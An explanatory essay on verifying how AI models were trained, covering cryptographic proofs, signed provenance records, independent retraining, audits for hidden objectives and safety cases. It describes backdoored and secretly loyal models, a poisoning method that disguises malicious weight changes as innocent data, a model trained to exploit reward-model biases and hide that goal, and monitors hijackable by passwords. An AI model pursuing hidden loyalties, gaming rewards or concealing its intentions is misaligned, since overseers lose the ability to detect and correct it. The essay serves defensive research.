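Cryptographic proofs can let others check a model's training without repeating it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents a way for a trainer to prove that each step followed the declared procedure without revealing the data. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

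### Signatures and records of data

To repeat a segment, the checker needs to know exactly which data went into it. Users also need to know that nobody has changed the weights since the check. The second problem is easier, and software developers have solved it with digital signatures. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models. The tool hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes with the publisher's secret key. If someone later changes even one bit of one weight, the model will no longer match its signature.

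A valid signature on a model's files shows that somebody with the publisher's key approved them. It doesn't show what the model does or how the publisher made it. SolarWinds, for instance, signed the update that contained the attackers' backdoor. A model with a planted backdoor would pass the same signature check.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which data, code and starting weights produced the model. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry would change every later hash and make the alteration obvious. The hashes don't show whether an entry was true when it was made, and the way to check that is to repeat the training.

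Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which calls itself a rough research note, considers what such records would add for a company worried about secret loyalties. It describes three levels of protection:

- Under Plan A, the company tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the trained model, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or instructions.
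- Under Plan B, it does everything except track the data.
- Under Plan C, it only audits the model. The note's author suspects that leading companies are in this position now.

Under Plan C, an attacker can train a disloyal copy and substitute it for the audited model, so he doesn't need to poison anything. A company could prevent much of this by checking a signature whenever it loads a model, as long as the attacker can't also sign files.

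Tracking the data makes poisoning harder because an attacker can't slip in an unlisted file, and auditors can search everything the model learned from. Tracking should help most against complicated behaviour, which takes many examples to teach. Lamerton and Roger found that a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after 896 training examples. The secret loyalty they trained into a model needed about 60,000 conversations and still didn't work every time.

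But a complete record can still list poisoned data that looks harmless. Forethought suggests testing an attack in which someone obtains the weights midway through training and makes a copy secretly loyal. The attacker calculates how the copy's weights differ from the original's, then searches for innocent-looking data that would shift the original's weights in the same direction. As a remedy, Forethought recommends treating data created during training with extra suspicion and admitting it only if the company has checked its origin.

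Banerjee writes in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that even auditors with the training logs couldn't tell that a model was passing on a loyalty through subliminal learning. This is right about the text in the logs, but a good record would also name the model that wrote each file. If that model later turned out to be corrupt, the company could trace every model trained on its output. Banerjee also recommends regular integrity checks on stored weights, and approval by several teams before a new model becomes the main one inside the company. He thinks these measures need effort more than research, while filtering data and auditing models are much harder.

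### Retraining with independent tools

The checks described so far mostly assume that the training tools are sound. If two companies use the malicious ONNX Runtime add-on that Rahaman and colleagues built, both may produce the same backdoored weights, just as independent rebuilders get the same bad binary from a corrupted compiler. Diverse double-compiling avoids this by using a compiler with a separate history. For a model, the tester would need a second training framework, a second deep-learning compiler and preferably chips from another manufacturer.

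The final comparison is the difficult part, because training has no equivalent of the second compilation in double-compiling, which removes the differences between the two compilers' output. Two sets of training tools that round differently produce slightly different models. If those models generate training data for their successors, the successors will differ as well.

An exact comparison would be possible if both sets of tools followed one written specification that fixed the order of every sum. IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic, already determines the result of each single addition. The specification would also have to define functions such as exponentials, which different chips calculate slightly differently. Arun and colleagues' library comes close to this, but both companies in their scheme use the same library. A check modelled on double-compiling would need a second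 version written by a separate team. The tester could then repeat a few randomly chosen segments with the independent tools. This would take much less computation than a second full run and would expose an add-on that had interfered with any of those segments.

Retraining with a second set of tools and comparing the weights would still miss a corrupted helper model, meaning an older model that wrote part of the training data. Both sets of tools train on the same text, so the resulting models inherit the same hidden preference and their weights still match. A corrupted `strip` that processes both sides of a comparison escapes detection in the same way. Replacing the helper with an unrelated model would change the data, so the weights would differ even if the original helper were sound. The tester would instead have to check the helper's training, then the training of any models that wrote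 the helper's data, and so on back to models trained only on text written by people.

Many testers would settle for comparing the model's behaviour with that of an independently retrained version. They could give both the same prompts and measure how far apart their probabilities for the next token are. Lamerton and Roger made a similar comparison between their secretly loyal models and the originals on ordinary conversations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It is 0.005 between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time. The three main loyal models scored between 0.002 and 0.004, so the loyalty training barely showed in these conversations.

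The scores were low partly because the training penalised any difference from the original on ordinary conversations, and an attacker could add the same penalty. An honestly retrained model would probably differ from the original more than the loyal models did, because it would start from different random numbers or round differently. A tester who allowed for those differences would also have to pass the loyal models.

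Comparison may work better during use, because an attacker's trigger then has to appear. Forethought suggests training a smaller model to imitate the suspect on data without the trigger, then watching for inputs on which the two suddenly disagree. The defender wouldn't need to guess the trigger in advance, but the method would also flag unusual, innocent requests that the smaller model handles badly. The note proposes this only as an experiment.

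### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can look for hidden behaviour in a finished model even if nobody can confirm how it was trained. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an auditing game in which Anthropic tested how well people do this. One group trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training, even when users wouldn't want the resulting answers. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in these reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of the biases and hide its objective.

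Four other teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective. They searched the data, got the model to give revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

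This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the training documents described the biases in plain words, so a team that found one strange document could search for more. Four teams are also too few to show how much each kind of access helped.

Anthropic then built an automated investigator and gave it the same task. In July 2025 the company reported that a single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

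Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026). Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, which it didn't admit to when asked. Their automated investigator did best with tools that use other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator, so a detection method that does well in isolation may not help in a real audit. Hidden behaviours were also harder to find when the researchers had taught them through example conversations instead of documents.

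Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor who doesn't know whom a model serves could try every plausible combination of person and trigger and look for an unusually strong response. When they tested a model with the politician it served and four others, using the known trigger, it gave loyal answers in 18% of attempts for that politician and 4% to 8% for the others. Testing 100 people with 100 triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

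In January 2026, before Lamerton and Roger's experiment, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Lamerton and Roger's models are counterexamples, but their loyalty was narrow, so it rarely showed. A model that pursued its principal's interests all the time would give auditors more to notice. Nobody has yet tried white-box methods on the narrowly loyal models.

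Lamerton and Roger had more success reviewing the training data, but the evidence is limited. When 12.5% of the data was bad, the reviewing model gave its highest rating to 7 of 100 samples, and 5 of those were bad. At about 3%, it gave that rating to 3 samples, of which 1 was bad. A random sample of 100 at the higher rate should contain about 12 bad conversations, so the model probably gave more than half of them a lower rating.

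Outside auditors are starting to get broader access. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four organisations, which can get checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the task. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

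This access is closer to what the successful teams had in Anthropic's game, but thezvi objects that it falls well short of an employee's and that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. As he describes them, the assessments cover behaviour, monitoring and the quality of tests, and none involves repeating part of the training to confirm where the weights came from.

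### What safety cases take as given

Developers have begun to combine such evidence in safety cases, a practice they borrowed from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. It wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

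OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines don't cover how a company later uses the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

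Each measure reduces one risk and relies on something else:

| Measure in OpenAI's guidelines | What the argument still assumes |
|---|---|
| AI agents and people review the training data | The agents have no hidden bias of their own, and the run used the data that they reviewed |
| Developers adjust the graders and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from them | The graders have no hidden preferences, and the software really does hide the reasoning |
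| Write-once storage keeps the records of what agents did | The software recorded everything correctly in the first place |
| Monitors raise an alarm, and the run pauses if nobody responds in time | The monitors don't share the fault they are looking for |

One of these assumptions has already failed without an attacker. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a mistake at OpenAI, where graders could see the model's reasoning during some of the training of recent models. A safety case stating that graders never see the reasoning would have been wrong. This matters because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

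The guidelines include ways to question such statements. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a second team member must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must begin the procedure for pausing every affected run. 卜's summary mentions no test of whether the training software matches its source code, and no independent rerun. The team member writing the dissent could ask for both.

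In another post, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about safety cases that work by listing the remaining risks. Such a list covers only the risks a team thought of, so a team that never considers its deep-learning compiler won't list it.

The guidelines deal most directly with helper models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a company should be able to identify everything it used a misaligned model for, including writing data and grading, so that it can remove the effects. Such a record would be very useful once somebody has discovered the misalignment. Until then, the safety case relies on the helper being sound. Removing the effects could also mean retraining every model that learned from the helper.

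By November 2026 OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on sandboxes, virtual machines, monitoring and a network with no live internet access. A safety case that relies on these controls needs to assume less about the weights and more about the software that contains them. The monitors may themselves be models, and Forethought warns that somebody with a secret password could take over such models. The sandboxes and virtual machines are ordinary programs, so a company could check them with reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling.
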